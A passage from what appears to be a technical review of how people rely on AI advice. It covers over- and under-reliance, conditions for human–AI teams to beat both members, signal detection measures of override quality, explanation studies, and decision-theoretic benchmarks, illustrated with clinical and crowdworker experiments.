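The views can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether over-reliance or under-reliance is the bigger problem. In the knee study, the final decision was wrong in 103 of the 306 cases with wrong advice, a traditional over-reliance rate of 34 percent. It was also wrong in 249 of the 1,242 cases with right advice, an under-reliance rate of 20 percent. But in 82 of those 103 over-reliance cases, the radiologist had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Among cases where the radiologist initially disagreed with the AI, over-reliance was only 9 percent and under-reliance was 84 percent. A hospital that used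 the traditional rates would train its radiologists to be more skeptical of the AI, even though they already rejected most of its corrections.

Some studies measure only one of the two failures. Thirteen of the 22 report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance, so at least five would miss a problem like the one in the knee study. Seven found that an intervention such as an explanation or a forced pause increased appropriate reliance, five found that it reduced it, and six found no clear effect. Some of this disagreement may come from the measures, since the studies define appropriate reliance differently. Nearly all of them used lay participants, many on tasks unrelated to anything they knew.

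### When a team beats both its members

The eight patterns show exactly when a team achieves complementary performance. Campagner and colleagues state two conditions:

- *Human correction*: when the final decision keeps the person's answer against the AI's, the person is right more often than the AI. In counts, 101 > 010.
- *Algorithmic correction*: when the final decision takes the AI's answer against the person's, the AI is right more often than the person. In counts, 011 > 100.

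The proof is a subtraction. Suppose that the person never changes an answer that the AI confirms, so that 001 and 110 are both zero. The team is then right in the patterns 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011 and 111. Subtracting the AI's total from the team's cancels 011 and 111 and leaves

team − AI = 101 − 010.

The person alone is right in 100, 101 and 111, so

team − person = 011 − 100.

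The team therefore beats the AI exactly when human correction holds, and beats the person exactly when algorithmic correction holds. A team that beats the more accurate of the two also beats the other, so showing that it beats both requires checking only human correction if the AI is more accurate, or only algorithmic correction if the person is.

People sometimes change an answer that the AI has confirmed. Both differences then shrink by 110 − 001, the number of confirmed answers that the person changed from right to wrong minus the number she changed from wrong to right. The team beats both members when each correction margin is larger than 110 − 001.

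Schemmer and colleagues give a similar formula for complementary performance, but it compares assisted performance only with the AI's. Their own experiment shows why that isn't enough. Without highlighting, people with advice were right on 53.9 percent of reviews, which beat the AI's 50 percent but not the 55.5 percent the same people had scored alone.

The conditions also show that appropriate reliance and complementary performance do not always occur together. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting right advice more often than rejecting it (011 > 010) and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it (101 > 100), so both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios must exceed 50 percent.

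Appropriate reliance by this definition isn't sufficient for complementary performance. Suppose that of 100 scans, the radiologist and the AI are both right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only she is right on 10 and neither is right on 10. She scores 70 alone and the AI scores 80. She accepts the AI's advice on 12 of the 20 scans where only it is right and rejects it on 7 of the 10 where only she is right, so her reliance is appropriate. The team scores 60 + 12 + 7 = 79, one fewer than the AI alone. When she kept her own answer against the AI's, she was right 7 times and wrong 8 times, so human correction fails.

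A team can be more accurate than both the person and the AI even when the person rejects right advice more often than they accept it. This happened in one of the seven studies, on ulcerative colitis, where clinicians rejected right advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. The clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and they kept a right answer against wrong advice 494 times, which more than made up for the right advice they rejected.

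Perfect reliance, with both ratios at 100 percent, would produce complementary performance whenever the person and the AI each get some cases right that the other misses, as long as the person doesn't change correct answers on which they agree. If either ratio is lower, the result also depends on how many cases only the person gets right and how many only the AI gets right, which the ratios don't measure.

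### Seven clinical studies

In all seven studies, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided again. The AI was real in the X-ray and colorectal studies, and the researchers simulated it in the others. The table first lists the four teams that failed to beat both their members, then the three that succeeded.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Switched to AI: right / wrong |
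|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Risk of bleeding, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
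| Spine X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Algorithmic correction held in every study, so every team performed better than the clinicians did alone. Human correction did not hold in the first four studies, where the AI performed better than the clinicians, but it did hold in the last three.

The conditions are arithmetic and use the same counts as the accuracies, so their match with the results does not independently confirm the theory. The counts do show where each team gained and lost. The X-ray team, for example, got 16 cases wrong that the orthopedist and the AI had both gotten right, and got only 10 right that both had gotten wrong. It still gained 9 points over the orthopedists alone because it resolved so many disagreements correctly.

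In the colitis study, more than half of the gain over unaided clinicians came from cases in which the clinician and the AI had both been wrong. If a task has only two possible answers, the clinician must have overturned an answer that the AI had just confirmed, and she might have done so on a second look without any AI. With more than two possible answers, the clinician and the AI can give different wrong answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the team can then choose an answer that neither proposed. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave out gains from cases in which both were wrong.

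The X-ray result is the most impressive of the seven but also the least secure. Campagner and colleagues describe 7 orthopedists and 12 images, which would give 84 decisions, but they count 288. The knee and ECG totals are also higher than the stated numbers of readers and cases would give. Because each clinician made many decisions, the decisions are not independent, and a lead as small as the 1.6 points in the colitis study could be due to chance.

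### Is there a "dominance trap"?

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can discourage clinicians from intervening, so they stop catching its mistakes. They recommend ways of working that slow people down and keep them using their own judgment.

Human correction failed in these studies because clinicians so often rejected right advice and kept their wrong answers. They gave up right answers for wrong advice far less often. In the knee study, they made the first error 238 times and the second 21 times. The counts were 102 and 12 for ECGs, 649 and 75 for bleeding, and 350 and 61 for bowel lesions.

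If the radiologists in the knee study had resisted every piece of wrong advice, they would have been right 21 more times, for a total of 1,217, which is still fewer than the AI's 1,242. If they had instead accepted 93 of the 284 right corrections rather than 46, they would have beaten the AI. The ECG and bleeding teams would also have stayed behind the AI even if they had resisted all wrong advice. Only the bowel lesion team, which fell 21 decisions short, could have closed the gap that way. It could also have done so by accepting 22 more of the 350 right answers it rejected.

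The comparison across studies doesn't fit the trap either. Clinicians resisted wrong advice 85 to 91 percent of the time in studies where the AI outperformed them, and 64 to 90 percent of the time in studies where they outperformed the AI. The colorectal endoscopists, who gave in most often, beat both baselines. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that MRI decisions showed a substantial *self-anchoring bias*, a tendency to stick to one's first answer, which undermined the AI's potential benefit. Clinicians might behave differently if they saw the advice from the start, but none of the seven studies tested that.

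A strong AI makes complementary performance harder because, when only one member of the team is right, it is more often the more accurate one. If someone keeps her own answer in nearly every disagreement, human correction will therefore fail when the AI is more accurate and hold when she is. Clinicians in the colitis study kept their own answers in 73 percent of disagreements, about as often as people in the four teams that failed, but their team succeeded.

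The colitis study is consistent with this habit explaining the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The X-ray and colorectal studies give some support to the other explanation, that people who are good at a task also judge advice well. Clinicians in both studies switched to right advice far more often than to wrong advice (81 against 10 percent in the X-ray study, and 77 against 36 percent in the colorectal study). Seven studies of different tasks aren't enough to show how much each explanation contributes.

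### What no combination rule can guarantee

Better habits might fix the knee team's problem. A hospital could also try to avoid it by combining the two answers with a formula, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this approach has a limit for yes-or-no questions. They assume that the person and the AI each give a probability and that both are *calibrated*. For example, when one of them gives a set of cases an 80 percent probability of being positive, 80 percent of those cases turn out to be positive. A combination rule takes the two probabilities and returns yes or no, for instance by averaging them or following whichever of the two is more confident.

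Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two members, whatever the cases are like, which is much easier than beating the better one. They prove that every reliable rule must always follow the same member, except when the other is completely certain. It can also break ties at exactly 50 percent in a fixed way. Any rule that combines the two in another way will sometimes be less accurate than both.

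An example with 17 patients shows how.

| Patients | Radiologist's probability of cancer | AI's probability of cancer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | Healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Cancer |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | Cancer |

The radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. The radiologist gives 40 percent to five patients, two of whom have cancer, and the AI gives 80 percent to fifteen, twelve of whom have it. If each answers "cancer" whenever their probability is above half, the radiologist is right on 15 patients and the AI on 14. Following the more confident of the two and averaging their probabilities both give "cancer" for every patient, so either rule is right on 14.

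If we add 17 more patients with the roles reversed, the radiologist and the AI are each right on 29 of the 34. Each rule is right on only 28, even though the radiologist and the AI reported their uncertainty honestly and accurately.

The general proof works the same way. If a rule doesn't always follow the radiologist, it overrules her for some pair of probabilities. Peng and colleagues construct a group of patients in which the radiologist and the AI are both calibrated but the rule is wrong whenever that pair occurs. In this group, the rule does worse than the radiologist and no better than the AI. They construct another group for a pair on which the rule overrules the AI, and combine the two groups.

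The rule fails because calibration describes each member's forecasts separately. The AI's 80 percent forecast is accurate over all fifteen patients, but none of the three patients to whom the radiologist gives 40 percent has cancer. Knowing when to trust the AI requires data on how often it is right for each forecast the radiologist makes. Complete certainty is the exception, because a calibrated forecast of 100 percent is right whatever the other member believes. A hospital could therefore let one member decide and have the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

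The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that a typical team will fail. A hospital can avoid that worst case if it uses past cases to learn which kinds each member handles better, or if it knows that their errors are independent. The theorem also doesn't cover a clinician who looks at the image again, because she is using more information than the two probabilities. The result depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If the score is the squared error of the probability, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the worse member. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

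In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examine how shared mistakes between a person and an AI limit their performance as a team. The correlation between their errors is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If the person and the AI are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 4 percent of cases, so someone who always chose the right answer whenever either gave it would reach 96 percent accuracy. With a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong in 16.8 percent of cases, and the same perfect chooser would reach only 83.2 percent.

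Guo and colleagues claim that above a certain correlation, no rule based on the two answers and their confidence can beat the better member of a pair. Their data support a weaker claim about averages. Among 4,000 pairings of people and AI models on image classification, pairs below the calculated threshold gained an average of 4.2 points, and pairs above it gained 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. The threshold is also unreliable for accurate members. When each member is right 80 percent of the time, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1, while their explanation of the formula gives 0.8. They note that the formula is exact only for members barely better than chance.

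A low correlation between people's errors and the AI's creates room for improvement, but people still have to choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, the correlation was 0.04 in the knee study and 0.01 in the X-ray study. Clinicians who always chose the right answer when either they or the AI had it would have reached about 95 percent accuracy in each study. With the AI's help, the orthopedists in the X-ray study reached 88 percent and the radiologists in the knee study reached 77 percent, mainly because the orthopedists accepted 81 percent of the AI's right corrections and the radiologists accepted only 16 percent.

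## How often people follow the AI, and how well they choose when to

When people start following more of an AI's advice, they follow more of its correct advice and more of its wrong advice, unless they can tell the two apart. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore separate the quantity of reliance (the share of advice a person follows) from its quality (how well the person chooses which advice to follow). Unlike the relative reliance ratios, their framework needs only the advice and the final decision, so it also works when people see the advice from the start.

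### The same adherence, very different accuracy

In their main example, an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions, and a person follows it on 7 and overrides it on 3. If her three overrides fall on the three wrong answers, she gets all 10 right. If they all fall on right answers, she gets 4. Each override of wrong advice adds a correct decision to the AI's score, and each override of right advice removes one:

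team accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides.

Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a person follows its advice 70 percent of the time. If she cannot tell right advice from wrong, she will override about 30 percent of each. She would then correct 9 of the AI's 30 mistakes and replace 21 of its 70 right answers with wrong ones, for a score of 70 + 9 − 21 = 58, which is 12 points lower than the AI's score alone. With the same 70 percent adherence, her accuracy could be anywhere from 40 percent, if she overrides only right answers, to 100 percent, if she overrides only mistakes.

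The same formula shows when a team cannot beat the AI. An AI with an accuracy of *a* percent makes 100 − *a* mistakes in 100 decisions. If the person overrides it more than twice that often, more than half of her overrides must be wrong, and the team does worse than the AI alone. Complementary performance is therefore impossible when adherence is below 2*a* − 100 percent. That limit is 40 percent when the AI's accuracy is 70 percent, 80 percent when its accuracy is 90 percent, and 98 percent when its accuracy is 99 percent.

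Opposite changes in behavior can raise accuracy by the same amount, so accuracy alone can hide the difference. Suppose people follow half of this AI's advice at random and get 50 percent of decisions right. With one new interface, they follow only 30 percent of the advice, and all the advice they follow is right. With another, they follow 90 percent, and they are wrong every time they override the AI. Accuracy rises to 60 percent in both cases.

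### A quality score that changes with adherence

Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, for how well people choose at a given level of adherence:

Q = (team accuracy − lowest possible accuracy) / (highest possible accuracy − lowest possible accuracy).

A Q of 1 means the best possible choices and 0 the worst. Someone who chooses blindly should get the same score however often she follows the AI, but she doesn't. With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, her scores would be:

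| Adherence | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy when choosing blindly | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 60% | 42% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 40% | 100% | 58% | 0.3 |

An interface that merely made people follow the AI less often would therefore seem to improve the quality of their reliance.

This happens because Q measures one of three things, depending on how often people follow the AI, and the value expected by chance is different for each. When people follow the AI more often than it is right, Q is the share of their overrides that were correct. At moderate adherence, it is the share of the AI's mistakes that they overrode. At very low adherence, it is the share of the advice they followed that was right.

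Schoeffer and colleagues mark the accuracy of a blind chooser in their diagrams but don't subtract it in their formula for Q. They also describe Q as independent of the AI's accuracy and use it to compare studies, although the AI's accuracy appears in the formula. In one experiment they examine, people followed 85.9 percent of the advice of an AI that was right 67.4 percent of the time. Q was 0.29, and blind choices would have scored 0.33, so people did slightly worse than chance. In another, people followed 59.6 percent of the advice of an AI that was right 57.1 percent of the time. Q was 0.53, and blind choices would have scored 0.43. The second group still did better than the first after subtracting the chance scores, but the difference in those scores accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.24 gap in Q.

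### Wrong advice as a signal

Psychologists have an older way to separate ability from habit. Signal detection theory distinguishes how well someone can detect a thing from how readily she reports it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems. For advice, the signal is a wrong recommendation and the response is an override, which gives two rates:

- The *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrong advice that the person overrides.
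- The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of right advice that she overrides.

The standard model assumes that each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion, and that wrong advice arouses more on average. Suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of advice, with the same spread, and the person overrides whenever it passes her cutoff. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. The *criterion*, c, shows how reluctant she is to override. If z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

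d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A radiologist who overrides 60 percent of the AI's wrong labels and 20 percent of its right ones has a d′ of 1.1 and a c of 0.3. A colleague who overrides 30 percent and 5 percent also has a d′ of 1.1, but her c is 1.1. They are equally good at telling wrong labels from right ones, but the colleague needs to be more suspicious before she overrides a label.

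Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this kind of model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from identifying skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. In these disagreements, they therefore rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time (H) and right advice 66 percent of the time (F). This gives a d′ of about 0.4, which means they could barely tell right advice from wrong, and a c of about −0.6, which means they strongly favored their own answers.

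Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement between the first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent of the time when it was wrong. That is a d′ of about 0.5, hardly better than with ordinary advice, but the second person was much less biased against the AI. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall. Most of that gain seems to come from avoiding people's attachment to their first answers rather than from detecting mistakes better. The procedure requires a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

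### How well people must discriminate as AI improves

The two rates give an exact condition for when overriding helps. Let *a* now be the AI's accuracy as a fraction. In a decision with two options, overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer, so correct overrides make up (1 − *a*) × H of all decisions. Wrong overrides make up *a* × F. The team beats the AI when the first quantity is larger, which means

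H / F > *a* / (1 − *a*).

To be more accurate than the AI alone, a person must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99 percent of the time. The condition is stricter when there are more than two options.

A person who catches every mistake an AI makes can still do worse than the AI alone if she also overrides its correct answers. Suppose the AI gets 99 of 100 decisions right. If she corrects its one mistake but overrides two correct answers, she and the AI together get 98 right.

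A person can raise her ratio by overriding the AI only when she is very suspicious, but then she misses most of its mistakes. The last two columns of the table show the most she could gain under the bell-curve model with the best cutoff.

| AI accuracy | H/F must exceed | F must stay below, even if H is 100% | Errors removed per 10,000 decisions, d′ = 1 | Errors removed per 10,000 decisions, d′ = 2 |
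|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 43% | 470 | 1,610 |
| 90% | 9 | 11% | 13 | 300 |
| 99% | 99 | 1% | Almost none | 5 |

With a d′ of 2 and a 99 percent accurate AI, the best policy is to override about 15 recommendations in 10,000. The AI will have been wrong in ten of those cases and right in five. Few people could learn that cutoff from experience, and an experiment would need a very large sample to detect the gain. The model underestimates the gain if some of the AI's mistakes are glaring, since a person can correct those with almost no risk of overriding a correct recommendation. If better AI systems make mistakes that are harder to notice, d′ would be lower and the model overestimates the gain.

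People tend to miss things more often when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this *prevalence effect* among people who labeled images. In one of its studies, when only 10 percent of images contained the target, pooling more people's judgments made misses more common. This happens when the typical person misses the target more often than not. A reviewer who checks a very accurate AI faces a similar task because the AI's mistakes are rare, although the targets in the study were not AI mistakes.

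Part of this shift is sensible. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best cutoff depends on how common the signal is and how much good or harm each outcome does. As the AI's mistakes become rarer, a person should need stronger grounds for overriding it. But if a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor should override a "healthy" label on weaker grounds. The condition above is then too strict, because it counts all errors equally.

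The AI can also help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones by showing how confident it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that people may decide better with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one, if the less accurate AI's confidence is a better guide to whether it is right.

### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the founding experiment on whether explanations help people notice wrong advice or just make them follow more advice, right or wrong. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved human–AI teams, but in those studies the AI alone did better than the team, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved the team's performance.

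Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, and about 100 in each condition completed the work. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84 percent of them. The third task had 20 logic questions from law school admission tests, and the AI was right on 65 percent. In the review tasks, participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, and they earned a bonus for getting more than 90 percent right, which they could not do by copying the AI every time.

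Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, which in the review tasks was a set of highlighted words or phrases. Some explanations supported only the AI's top answer, some supported its top two answers, and some included the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. In some conditions, a person wrote the explanation instead of the AI.

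On beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone and 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone scored 84 percent, so for every 50 reviews, people corrected about two and a half more of its answers than they changed from right to wrong. People using the AI also did better than either people or the AI alone on the other two tasks. Explanations did not detectably increase the gains on any task. For example, accuracy on beer reviews was 88 percent when people were given an explanation of the AI's answer.

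On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations were about 5 percent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to discount its advice. The switching explanations made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but this didn't improve their final accuracy, which also depends on whether people can find the right answer once they doubt the AI.

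### Showing how the AI reached its answer

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had 240 participants each judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only the overall advice. Others also saw what the model had concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone, which is a newer kind of transparency. Half of each group also saw written explanations. The rates below come from the paper's counts of followed and overridden advice.

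| What participants saw | H | F | H/F | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 44% | 32% | 1.4 | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate advice | 36% | 28% | 1.3 | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 40% | 28% | 1.4 | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, explained | 35% | 23% | 1.6 | 0.38 | 66.9% |

With a 75 percent accurate AI, H/F has to exceed 3 for people using the AI to do better than the AI alone. None of the four groups came close to that ratio, and all did 8 to 13 points worse than the AI alone.

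Accuracy, which the researchers call appropriate reliance and use as their main measure, rose by 5.1 points from the plainest display to the fullest. But adherence also rose, from 64.9 to 74.1 percent. With a 75 percent accurate AI, every extra 10 points of adherence adds 5 points of accuracy even if people choose blindly when to follow it, so the rise in adherence alone would have added 4.6 of the 5.1 points. The differences in d′ could be due to chance.

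When the two separate assessments agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice more often (80.0 percent of the time, up from 70.8) but to override wrong advice less often (25.0 percent, down from 37.5). When the assessments conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or not. Participants were therefore wrong to treat agreement as evidence that the AI was right. Because the separate advice gave them no useful signal, the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use disagreement in a system where it does predict mistakes.

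### Showing evidence about the case

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found a form of help that seemed to improve discrimination. Online raters checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5 percent, while a majority vote of raters was right on 71.3 percent. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the raters' vote elsewhere raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

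Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. The best results came from showing only search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

| Accuracy of raters | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

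If disagreeing with the AI's hidden verdict counts as an override, d′ rose from about 0.9 for unaided raters to 1.2 for raters shown quotations. Quotations significantly improved accuracy when the AI was right, but the smaller improvement when it was wrong was not statistically significant. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 percent when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The size of the overall benefit from quotations is somewhat uncertain. Overall accuracy with quotations was 73.3 percent, and Jain and colleagues report 69.3 percent for unaided raters, but the rates for those raters imply about 67 percent.

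These results fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. A quotation from a web page is evidence about the sentence, while the separate assessments in the used-car experiment only gave people more information about the AI.

Quotations no longer helped detectably in a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice and unaided raters reached 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences. The AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Practice also makes it harder to interpret the study's best result, an accuracy of 91.3 percent from combining the AI with raters who saw quotations. Jain and colleagues compare it with the 89.3 percent from the first round, but some of the later raters had already taken part in earlier rounds. In the last round, combining the AI with raters who saw no quotations gave 90.3 percent.

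*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on harder and more varied tasks, had less encouraging results. The tasks included questions on specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9 percent of the questions correctly, and sending questions to people based on the model's confidence raised this only to 69.3 percent. The model's confidence was similar for its right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to which questions to send to people.

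Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7 percent. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

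## Pricing mistakes against the best possible decision-maker

Hit rates and false-alarm rates score each override by whether the advice turned out to be wrong. All three views of appropriate reliance in the review by Raees and Papangelis also depend on how the advice turned out. Judging by outcomes can penalize a sound decision. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details. An AI predicts that both applicants will repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she could not have known which applicant would default.

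Fok and Weld call this standard *outcome-graded* reliance. They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if a person accepts the AI's advice when the AI is likely to outperform her and rejects it otherwise.

A decision-maker has to judge from what she knows whether she or the AI is likely to do better on a case. If she knows only their track records, her best policy is always to follow the one with the better record, so she can never outperform that one. She can do better if she also knows which cases the AI handles badly, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The AI's recommendation can also help her judge when to rely on it. If the AI rarely raises a false alarm, she can accept its alarms and save her effort for checking its all-clears.

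In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. Their AI is right 10 percent of the time, but its explanations let them recognize every case in which it is right. With the AI, Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent and Blake 55 percent, yet both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld use the example to argue against outcome grading, but Avery and Blake also both follow the best available strategy, so strategy grading wouldn't distinguish between them either.

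The problem in the loan example matters less when comparing groups. If two groups judge the same cases with different interfaces, bad luck affects both about equally, so the group with fewer inappropriate choices probably chose better. But the count can't show how many of those choices anyone could have avoided.

### An ideal decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures strategy-graded reliance by comparing people with an imaginary ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's unaided answer, the AI's answer and any explanation. It also knows how often the person and the AI are each right in similar cases, and adopts whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. The payoff can be one point for a correct answer, a sum of money or any other score.

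The method uses four quantities besides the person's own payoff:

- The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which someone goes with the AI.
- The *rational baseline* is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. It is the score that a team must beat to achieve complementary performance.
- The *rational benchmark* is the payoff of the ideal decision-maker.
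- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the highest payoff the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did. To reach it, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the disagreements where its advantage is largest, until the quota runs out.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case. Guo and colleagues express a person's shortfall as two shares of that gap:

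reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − person's payoff) / (benchmark − baseline).

*Reliance loss* is the drop in decision quality from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right each time. On the 60 clear scans, the AI is right with probability 0.8. On the other 40, which are blurry, it is right with probability 0.3. Always following the AI gives 48 + 12 = 60 correct answers, and always following the radiologist gives 40, so the baseline is 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the clear scans and the radiologist on the blurry ones, and gets 48 + 28 = 76 correct answers.

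| When the person follows the AI | Correct | Best possible at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the 60 clear scans | 76 | 76 | 0% | 0% |
| On the 60 clear scans and 20 blurry ones | 68 | 68 | 50% | 0% |
| On 60 scans at random | 52 | 76 | 0% | 150% |
| On 80 scans at random | 56 | 68 | 50% | 75% |
| On all 100 scans | 60 | 60 | 100% | 0% |

Someone who follows the AI on 60 scans chosen at random has the ideal reliance level and no reliance loss, but she gets only 52 scans right overall, 8 fewer than if she had always followed the AI. Her discrimination loss is above 100 percent because she missed the possible gain of 16 and also fell below the baseline.

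Some mistakes lose more correct answers than others. Keeping the radiologist's answer on a clear scan loses 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 correct answers on average, and following the AI on a blurry one loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The random chooser makes each mistake 24 times, for an expected loss of 14.4 + 9.6 = 24 correct answers. If the AI's chance of being right were 0.51, keeping the radiologist's answer would lose only 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition treats a near tie like this the same as a case where one answer is clearly better.

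By the usual count, even the ideal decision-maker makes 24 inappropriate choices. On the clear scans, 12 of the 60 AI answers it accepts are wrong, and on the blurry scans, 12 of the 40 AI answers it rejects are right. Its relative AI reliance is 80 percent and its relative self-reliance 70 percent. Nobody with the same information could reliably do better, so researchers can't expect 100 percent on both ratios.

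The last rows of the table show how the two losses can mislead. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, even though she never tries to tell the cases apart, because a reliance level of 100 percent leaves no choice about which cases to follow it on. An interface that pushed people toward always accepting advice would therefore seem to improve their discrimination. The "ideal" reliance level is ideal only for someone who can pick the right cases. A person who chooses at random gets 52 right at that level, 56 if she follows the AI more often, and 60 if she always follows it.

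### Estimating the ideal from real data

To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how likely each side is to be right in each kind of case. If the same few kinds of case come up many times, they can count how often each side was right. But hotel reviews and criminal records are nearly all different, so each may appear in the data only once, with only one outcome.

If the researchers treat every case as its own kind, whichever side was right in a case will seem to have been certain to be right. An ideal decision-maker who relied on those data would choose correctly every time, so the benchmark in the example would rise from 76 to 100. A person who made the best possible choices and got 76 right would then have a discrimination loss of (100 − 76) / (100 − 60) = 60 percent, entirely because of bad luck. This estimate therefore brings back grading by outcome, which the framework was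 meant to replace.

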